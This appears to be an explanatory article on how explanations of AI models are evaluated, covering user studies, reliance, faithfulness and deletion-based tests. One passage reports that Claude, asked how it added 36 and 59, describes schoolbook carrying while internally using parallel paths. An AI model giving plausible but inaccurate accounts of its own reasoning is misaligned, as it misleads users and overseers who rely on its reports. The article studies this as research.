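# Human-subject utility studies, faithfulness tests and causal interventions as standards for judging explanations of AI models

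## What an explanation claims, and three ways to evaluate one

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it computes its outputs in general. Researchers work on such explanations because most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure. Nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads ordinary code to see why it does what it does. This research is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability, and it draws on machine learning and human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems.

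People want explanations for different reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions a clinician who needs to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the input feature that caused a model's error. Whether an explanation helps such a person is a separate question from whether it is true of the model, and researchers have built tests for both. Understanding these tests requires knowing what kind of thing an explanation is.

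### The forms an explanation takes

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) sorts explanations of language models into feature attributions, descriptions of internal circuits, and text the model itself writes.

A feature attribution gives each feature of the input a score for its importance to the output. For example, if a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, an attribution for the review "slow to start, but a delight" might give "delight" a score of 0.6, "slow" a score of −0.2 and the other words almost nothing. A heatmap typically displays these scores, with "delight" in the strongest colour. Some methods highlight a few words without giving scores, and researchers call the highlighted words a rationale.

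Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for scoring the factors behind a loan refusal, which Shanklin and colleagues describe in detail. It compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, and divides the difference between the model's scores for the two among factors such as credit history and debt. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each factor's changes over every possible order. Suppose that credit history and debt are the only factors, that a higher score means a higher risk of default, and that the reference profile scores 0 and the applicant 2.0. Switching only credit history raises the score to 1.0, and switching only debt raises it to 0.4. Credit history therefore adds 1.0 if it is switched first and 1.6 if second, while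 debt adds 0.4 if first and 1.0 if second. The averages are 1.3 for credit history and 0.7 for debt, which sum to the full difference of 2.0. A refusal notice with room for one reason would name credit history because its share is larger.

A text explanation gives reasons in sentences. If a user asks why a film review counts as positive, a language model might write that the critic found the opening slow but enjoyed the film as a whole. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text rationales like this from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. Unlike a heatmap, a text explanation can mention things that are not in the input, such as background knowledge about the director. Much of its appeal is that it reads like the reasons one person gives another.

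A circuit is a subset of a model's internal components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) described a very small one. They trained a language model on Python code and forced most of its connection strengths to zero so that people could trace the remaining connections. In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that picks the right mark has 12 nodes (individual components) and 9 edges (connections). An early layer computes two signals, one that is positive at any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from one position in the text to another,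 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to where the quoted text ends. The model then outputs the matching mark.

Circuits in ordinary commercial models are much harder to describe completely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activates components that represent Dallas being in Texas and combines them with a separate representation of Austin as the capital of Texas. Even on short prompts like this one, the study's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

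### Fixing the claim

An explanation is true or false only once someone specifies what it claims about the model. Shanklin and colleagues make this point about attributions and rationales, which leave their claims open. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "delightful", either word alone is enough for a positive label, and the explanation highlights only "wonderful". The explanation is correct if the highlight means that "wonderful" is enough for the label, but wrong if it means that the label depends on "wonderful", because "delightful" alone would produce the same label.

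The loan figures can be misread in a similar way. Repairing the applicant's credit history would lower the risk score by 1.6, from 2.0 to the 0.4 that debt produces alone, but an applicant who sees 1.3 beside "credit history" might expect a drop of 1.3. That figure is correct as an average over the orders in which the factors can be switched, but it is a poor forecast of how much this applicant's score would fall.

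Regulation sometimes settles part of what an explanation claims. Under 1976 amendments to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it does not require the creditor to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Which factors count as principal remains partly open. Shanklin and colleagues point to two methods that the official guidance offers as examples. One compares the applicant with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, the other with the average of all applicants. An applicant who fell furthest behind one group on income and furthest behind the other on credit history would receive different reasons for the same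 refusal, depending on the method.

### The 2017 taxonomy

Much of the vocabulary for evaluating explanations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They thought researchers relied too much on knowing a good explanation when they saw one. Some researchers showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then looked for the best model within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as a system's ability to give its reasons, or show its workings, in a form that a human can understand. Their definition does not separately require that the explanation be true of the model.

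They do not think every system needs this ability. Machines sort mail by postal code and warn aircraft of collisions without giving reasons, and people accept this either because errors have no serious consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. They think the ability is needed when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that people want something from the system that they have not managed to write down as a quantity to measure or optimise. A bank that wants a fair loan model may protect the groups it thought of and miss a bias it did not foresee. The designers of a clinical system may optimise it for cholesterol control and forget to ask whether patients will keep to the treatment. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Scientific problems are also incompletely specified, because researchers cannot say in advance what the knowledge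 they want will consist of. So is a trade-off between two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, when nobody knows how much of one must be given up for the other.

Incompleteness in this sense differs from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason about it formally. Error bars don't account for considerations that the designers left out, but an explanation gives someone a chance to notice them.

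By this argument, if people turn to explanations because they could not write down everything they wanted, a formal score for the explanation may omit the same things. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formal scores under certain conditions, alongside two kinds of evaluation that use human subjects.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its real users on their real task. If the purpose is to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors or find something new. Where the full task would take too long, the same experts can do a shorter or partial version, which also makes it easier to find volunteers. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped. These experiments are hard to run because they take a lot of time from specialists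 who have little to spare. But they directly test whether the explanation helps with the system's purpose, and anyone who claims that an explanation works in a particular application should look for this kind of evidence. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that few do, at least for language-processing models.

Human-grounded evaluation keeps the human subjects but simplifies the task. Lay people can take part, so participants are cheaper and more numerous, and experimenters can control conditions that they couldn't control on a hospital ward. For instance, to learn which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure, experimenters can invent an abstract task and hold its overall complexity fixed. The approach suits general questions about the quality of explanations, but Speith and Langer (2023) point out in *A New Perspective on Evaluation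 Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that it reveals little about specialised settings.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of human-grounded experiments measure different things. In binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures their preference. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Both simulation tasks have right answers, which the experimenter can find by running the model.

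Forward simulation is easy to set up badly. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noticed that many explanations reveal the output that participants are supposed to predict. LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input, comes with the model's predicted probability, so a participant only has to read it off. Hase and Bansal therefore had participants study one set of examples and make predictions on another. In their test on film reviews, participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs, predict its outputs for new reviews, return to the same 16 with explanations added, and then predict again. The gain between the two rounds measures what the explanations contributed, though it may include some benefit from seeing the examples twice. The experimenters also balanced the items between cases where the model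 is right and where it is wrong, because otherwise a participant could do well by judging the reviews and ignoring the model.

Hase and Bansal changed the counterfactual simulation task so that participants see an edited input and predict what the model will do with it. This is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent the edit. Hong and Roth run a similar test with a new question about the same passage, but another language model makes the predictions, so the test no longer measures what a person can do.

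Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no participants. The researcher instead computes a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. A typical measure is sparsity, by which an explanation with four features scores better than one with forty. This kind of evaluation costs far less than a human experiment and needs no approval from an ethics board. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the measure. For example, a researcher may improve the accuracy of decision trees without testing anyone if earlier work has shown that people understand decision trees. They add that formal measures may also be appropriate when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that functionally-grounded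 evaluation now dominates the literature.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted each kind of evaluation to inform the others. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell would hold one method's performance on one task. Statistical analysis of the table could suggest which factors make an explanation work, such as how much time a reader has or how many separate pieces of information there are to take in, and cheap experiments with lay people could test those suggestions. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell would need an experiment in a real application. Meanwhile, they asked researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, so someone who says that an explanation helps in a hospital should provide evidence from a hospital, or from a task close to it.

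*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* later blurred the taxonomy by applying "functionally-grounded" to tests of how well an explanation reflects the model, whereas the 2017 examples concern measures such as sparsity. Sparsity is a proxy for human understanding, so an experiment with people can show whether it is a good one. A measure of how well an explanation reflects the model is not a proxy for anything human, and it is much less clear how a user study could validate it.

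### Utility, faithfulness and plausibility

The taxonomy sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. Researchers use another set of terms for the property that an evaluation measures, and Sun treats these properties as complementary dimensions of quality. Utility is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

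Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that authors often conflated plausibility with faithfulness, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasons. An explanation that is convincing but false may be the worst outcome.

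When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic found that the model instead uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit exactly. Together they give 95. Claude's explanation is plausible, and most readers would accept it, but it is false and probably wouldn't help anyone predict which sums Claude gets wrong.

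Image classifiers provide the reverse case. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took networks that sort small photographs into ten classes and searched each photograph for a minimal set of pixels that would keep a network at least 99% confident in its answer. These sets covered less than 5% of the image on average, and they look like nonsense to people. As a claim that these pixels suffice for this network, the explanation is correct by construction. It is also specific to the network. In a related test, one network classified its own 5% pixel sets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same design managed 25.8% on them. The pixels don't help a person check whether the photograph shows a ship or a frog. They did help the researchers find a flaw in the classifiers, so the usefulness of an explanation depends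 on the task.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, though the examples are more contrived. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the heatmaps misreport what the model relied on. This gain still depends partly on plausibility, but a small change to the example removes that dependence. If the heatmap marked only commas for right answers and only full stops for wrong ones, and users were told the code, their decisions would improve even though nobody would find either heatmap a convincing account of the model's reasons. The example is far-fetched, because the system would already have to detect when the model errs. A milder form of the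 original version is more realistic. Wherever better-looking explanations tend to accompany right answers, even slightly, users will do better, and that gain is not evidence of faithfulness.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes a more practical case that explanations of doubtful faithfulness can be useful. It suggests that a language model could set out the clinical evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who would weigh the text as an argument. It also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may be too technical to act on. These positions are consistent if the doctor reads the text only as an argument about the patient, which other evidence can confirm or refute, and not as a report on the model.

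Researchers use simulation to test both faithfulness and utility. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats it as a test of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses much the same test to measure utility. When the observer is a person, any gain in accuracy that the explanation causes is by definition utility for the task of predicting the model. Whether the gain is also evidence of faithfulness depends on whether an unfaithful explanation could have produced it.

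The loan notice has to be both useful and faithful. As Shanklin and colleagues read the history of the US law, Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, which works only if the stated grounds are the real ones. The notice should also help applicants learn where they fell short, so the CFPB warns that more than four reasons are unlikely to help them. An experimenter would test whether people learn from a notice by giving it to some and not to others, then measuring whether it improves their performance on a stated task. Testing whether the notice gives the real grounds would involve the scoring model rather than the applicants. The experimenter would delete parts of the model's input or replace numbers that it computes along the way, then check whether the model behaves as the explanation claims.

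## Experiments on whether explanations help people decide

The most direct test of an explanation's utility is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare how well they decide. Researchers usually run this test as a randomised experiment, using a task whose right answers they already know, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether a past student dropped out of university. They train a model to do the task, or script the answers of a simulated one, and choose cases so that they know how often it is right. They then randomly assign participants to decide alone, with the model's recommendation (often including its confidence), or with the recommendation and an explanation of it. Everyone judges the same or comparable cases, often for a bonus that rises with the number of correct answers.

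Comparing people who decide alone with people who see only the model's recommendation measures the effect of the advice. Comparing this second group with people who also see an explanation measures the effect of the explanation, which is its utility for the task. Without the recommendation-only group, researchers cannot separate the two effects and may attribute to the explanation a gain that the advice alone would have produced.

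Experimenters also choose when the AI's advice appears. In a one-step design, participants see it from the start. In a two-step design, they answer first, then see the advice and may change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, 20 of which used the two-step design. This design lets experimenters see who changed their answer and whether they were right to, but answering first may also affect how people respond to the advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites one earlier experiment in which answering first made people less likely to agree with the AI, and another in which it made their final decisions more accurate. Results from two-step experiments may therefore not apply to workplaces where the advice appears from the start.

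### Accuracy, reliance and trust

The main outcome is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Trust is an attitude, which experimenters measure by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this AI". A person's trust may not match their reliance, because they may rely on a system they distrust if they have no alternative.

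A two-step design, in which people answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, allows finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

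Reliance on an AI can change considerably while accuracy stays the same. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, participants accept 72 of its 80 right answers and reject 10 of its 20 wrong ones, so they get 82 cases right. With explanations, they accept 76 of the right answers but reject only 6 of the wrong ones, so they again get 82 right. The explanations reduce under-reliance by four cases and increase over-reliance by four, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

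### Explanations against plain advice

Several early experiments reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In one, accuracy at identifying fake hotel reviews was 51% for people alone, 75% for people with the AI's help and 87% for the AI alone. On such a task, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their accuracy, even if it gives them no information about the case in front of them.

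Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants labeled beer reviews and book reviews as positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). There were 50 reviews of each kind, of which the AI labeled 84% correctly, and 20 logic questions, of which it answered 65% correctly. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants learned after every case whether they had been correct. The researchers set the bonuses for reviews so that nobody could earn the larger ones just by copying the AI.

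On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time, more often than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, in which the attribution method LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference. The other two tasks gave the same result.

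On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects offset each other. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who had seen the AI fail on obvious cases learned to discount it. These estimates need some caution. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews of each kind and wrong on only eight, so the evidence about over-reliance comes from eight texts per kind, however many people read them.

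The experimenters also tried showing the case for both answers, and an adaptive version that showed the opposing case only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, they had a researcher choose the phrases to highlight instead of using LIME. None of these versions did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone, although the adaptive one made people agree less often with an uncertain AI. No automated method produced usable explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher condensed the explanations of correct answers from a preparation book and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong answers. Because these explanations did not come from the model, that part of the experiment tested whether arguments help people decide, and its results are not evidence for or against any method of explaining a model.

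In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the persuasiveness of a language model's explanation affects people's decisions. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a secondary school student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the other three also saw a text explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been correct.

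Neither the style of the explanation nor having one at all made a significant difference to accuracy. However, people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, and reliance fell back with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and that people who saw only the prediction were better at telling the two apart. The experiment had no group deciding alone, so it cannot show how much the predictions themselves helped, but comparing people with and without explanations was enough to isolate the effect of the explanation.

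### Pooling the experiments

The result of a single experiment depends on its task, so it helps to look at the average across many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size is the result of one comparison, and an experiment with several conditions contributes several. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

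People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. One set of experiments in the sample used the same interface and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

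Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. This agrees with the randomised experiments but is weaker evidence, because the pooled experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. An average effect near zero could also mean that explanations help in some settings and harm in others.

The same researchers later found an association in the opposite direction, with people gaining more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (by 0.35). The gain over working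 alone includes the effect of the AI's advice, and systems that give explanations may also give better advice. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the result as a hypothesis to test in new experiments.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the earlier null result partly reflects how little participants could learn. Of the 74 papers, only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants can't learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany good advice. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.31. When they received both, the combination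 did better by 0.3, though that estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain.

The idea is plausible, but no experiment in the sample randomized feedback. Bansal et al. and Marusich et al. both gave feedback after every case, and explanations did not improve on plain advice in either experiment. Berger et al. also measure something different. A person and a model together can outperform either one alone, as they did on the beer reviews, even if the explanation contributes nothing.

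### Ratings and simplified tasks

Asking people which explanation they prefer is much easier than measuring their decisions, and so is forward simulation, in which they predict the model's output. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether these substitutes lead to the same conclusions as the real task. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, correct on three-quarters of the meals, explained its answers either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

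In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about the fat content of food. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI showed similar plates or listed ingredients, but they trusted it more when it showed similar plates, and 62% said they would prefer that version for judging fat content. In the second experiment, 102 people made the decision about fat themselves, and 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, which they also trusted more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people were right only 48% of the time with ingredients, compared with 63% with similar plates. A designer who relied on trust or preference in the second experiment would therefore have chosen the version that left people more exposed to the AI's mistakes, while accuracy in forward simulation would have shown no difference between the versions.

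Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the discrepancy, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when judging a meal themselves. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simulation task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them study them.

Spillner and colleagues found direct evidence that people often skip explanations. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. To check whether people were reading, the experimenters hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed it. The instruction came in an easy case where the AI agreed with the participant's first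 answer, so people had little reason to read on. They generally spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. They did take care over the task itself, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions. A randomised experiment measures the effect of offering an explanation, so if few people read it, even a good explanation will appear to do little.

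Explanations improved real decisions in the experiment on meals. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendation. The 68% figure comes from 19 people, and the statistical test treated each answer as a separate observation, as if 24 answers from one person were as informative as one answer from each of 24 people. This makes the difference look more certain than it is, although Buçinca and colleagues report that repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

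### How much an explanation could be worth

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may have been poor, the participants may have ignored it, or the task may have left nothing to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, distinguish these possibilities by asking how well an ideal reasoner would do. This reasoner knows exactly how often each combination of evidence occurs with each true answer, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and always takes the action with the best expected score. No person with the same evidence can do better on average.

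The researchers define three values of an explanation. The theoretic value is how much better the ideal reasoner does with the evidence about each case than without any, which is the most that any explanation could improve someone's performance on the task. The human-complementary value is the part of this potential that people's decisions do not already capture. The researchers calculate it by comparing the ideal reasoner's score when it sees the evidence with its score when it sees only the decisions people made without an explanation. The behavioral value, which a randomised experiment measures, is the actual change in people's performance when they receive the explanation.

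Suppose people have to say which of 100 hotel reviews are fake, half of them are, and each correct answer earns one point. The scores might look like this:

| Who decides, and what they see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner, told only that half the reviews are fake | 50 |
| Ideal reasoner, with only the decisions people made without an explanation | 80 |
| Ideal reasoner, with those decisions and the explanation | 82 |
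| Ideal reasoner, with the reviews | 95 |
| People, with the reviews and the AI's prediction | 80 |
| People, with the explanation as well | 84 |

The theoretic value is 95 minus 50, or 45 points. The human-complementary value is 95 minus 80, or 15 points, because people already capture the rest. The behavioral value is 84 minus 80, or 4 points. The useful comparison for this gain is with the 15 points that people were missing, rather than the 45 points at stake in the task. An experimenter who knew only the 4-point figure might call the explanation weak. The explanation by itself supplies 2 of the 15 points, and the other 13 require information in the reviews. People gained more than 2 points, so the explanation must also have helped them make better use of what they were reading.

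Guo and colleagues also prove that the ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation that a method computes from the input and the prediction. Call the input x, the prediction ŷ, the explanation z and the true answer s. Since z is a function of x and ŷ, anyone who knows x and ŷ and the rule for computing z can work it out. For a given x and ŷ the explanation is the same whatever the true answer happens to be, so seeing it cannot favour one answer over another:

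p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The ideal reasoner holds the same beliefs with and without the explanation, so it takes the same action and gets the same expected score. The published proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that if one body of evidence can be generated from another without further knowledge of the truth, it is never more useful than the other for any decision. The explanation can be generated from the input and prediction, so adding it to them doesn't make them more useful. Adding it doesn't make them less useful either, because dropping it recovers the original pair.

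By the same reasoning, the prediction is also worthless to an ideal reasoner who can see everything the model sees. People, unlike the ideal reasoner, use models because they cannot extract everything that an X-ray or a long document contains, and explanations can help them for the same reason. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could work. Someone who perceives the evidence imperfectly may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the truth than how the raw evidence does. Someone who understands the evidence but chooses carelessly may use the highlighted words to check whether the prediction makes sense. Both need some prior knowledge of the subject. A complete novice has nothing to check the highlights against, and would benefit only if the explanation directly indicated how likely the AI was to be right.

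A perfectly faithful explanation would not improve an ideal reasoner's decisions, and it would barely improve those of people who already made nearly full use of the evidence. A null result is therefore not evidence that an explanation misdescribes the model. Before drawing any conclusion from a null result, the experimenter has to know how much people's decisions could have improved.

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to the review data from Bansal and colleagues. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions had not already captured, except for the highlights for the AI's answer on book reviews. The behavioral values were correspondingly small, ranging from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. In an earlier experiment with fake hotel reviews, people without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value. Heatmaps raised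 accuracy by 10 points and similar examples raised it by 8, but random heatmaps also raised it by 7.

They conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing result on sentiment before anyone ran the experiment. This is too strong as a general rule, because an explanation that contains little new information can still help people use the text in front of them. In their own analysis of the fake reviews, most of the potential benefit came from this. Their measures can show that a task leaves no room for improvement, but when there is room, only an experiment with people can show whether a particular explanation improves their decisions.

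### Faults in the design of user studies

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. They found that the typical study had no baseline or no placebo explanations, could not be reproduced, did not discuss its limitations, and tested the method with people and in settings that were little like those it was intended for.

Better design would fix the first two faults with little extra work. Adding a baseline group that sees the AI's recommendation without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect. In the experiment on meals, people who saw any explanation trusted the AI more than people who saw none, but that comparison doesn't show whether they were responding to the content of the explanations or just to the presence of something that looked like a reason. Adding a placebo group that sees random or empty explanations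 can test this, since the content matters if real explanations outperform placebos.

A short pilot would also keep researchers from running a large experiment on a task where people have little to gain. Guo and colleagues recommend first collecting the decisions a sample of people make without explanations, and then choosing explanations that supply what those people miss. Including more cases where the AI is wrong would also help, because only six or eight such cases give little evidence about over-reliance in general.

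Poor reproducibility is mainly a fault of reporting. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, found that many user studies omitted participants' characteristics, described the procedure unclearly or did not specify what they measured. Experimenters could correct all of this without changing the experiment, by publishing their materials and following a reporting standard. They could also easily discuss their studies' limitations, but to fix a limitation such as a missing baseline, they would have to change the experiment.

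Studies that resemble real use are much more expensive. Application-grounded evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the most direct evidence, remains rare in this literature. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Bansal and colleagues collected earlier experiments, including one on predicting hypoxaemia, a dangerous shortage of oxygen in the blood. It measured accuracy as the chance of giving a patient who develops the condition a higher risk than one who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People alone scored 0.66, people with an AI that explained its predictions scored 0.78, and the AI alone scored 0.81. These figures include no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the gain may have come entirely from the predictions.

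Guo and colleagues also studied a medical example, deciding from hospital records and chest X-rays whether a patient needed an invasive procedure. The X-rays contained much useful information that the medical decisions in their data did not reflect, and common explanation methods supplied little of it on their own. But Guo and colleagues inferred those decisions by applying a rule to written radiology reports, and no doctor used an explanation. Evidence from crowd workers is a doubtful substitute for tests with doctors, because the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. An explanation that fails to help crowd workers might still help a specialist who knows what to look for.

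## Tests that delete parts of the input

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is true of the model by experimenting on the model itself, without human subjects. If an explanation marks a word as important to an output, deleting the word should change the output, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it does.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued in *RISE* that comparing heatmaps with human annotations can penalise a correct heatmap, which is a better reason to leave people out of the test than saving money. Researchers had been comparing heatmaps with boxes that people drew around the object in a photograph. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a heatmap that correctly marks the road would then score badly because the road is outside the box. Akter et al. (2026) apply the same reasoning to tumour scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation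 Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. A heatmap that overlaps better with the tumour doesn't establish that the classifier relies on the tumour more.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each label. Call the input x, the highlighted words R, and the probability that the model gives to its original prediction s. Then:

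comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness counts in favour of an explanation, because it means the model lost much of its confidence without the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the model's confidence stayed close to its original level with the highlighted words alone.

Suppose a review contains both "great" and "superb", and a classifier gives a score of 0.9 if either word is present and 0.1 otherwise.

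| Highlighted | Score without it | Score with it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "great" and "superb" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "film" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Highlighting "great" gets a perfect sufficiency score, which adding "superb" doesn't improve. But highlighting "great" does no better on comprehensiveness than highlighting "film", which the classifier ignores. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words, and sufficiency tests whether those words alone are enough to produce it. If the classifier needed both "great" and "superb", highlighting only "great" would get the best comprehensiveness score and the worst sufficiency score, both 0.8.

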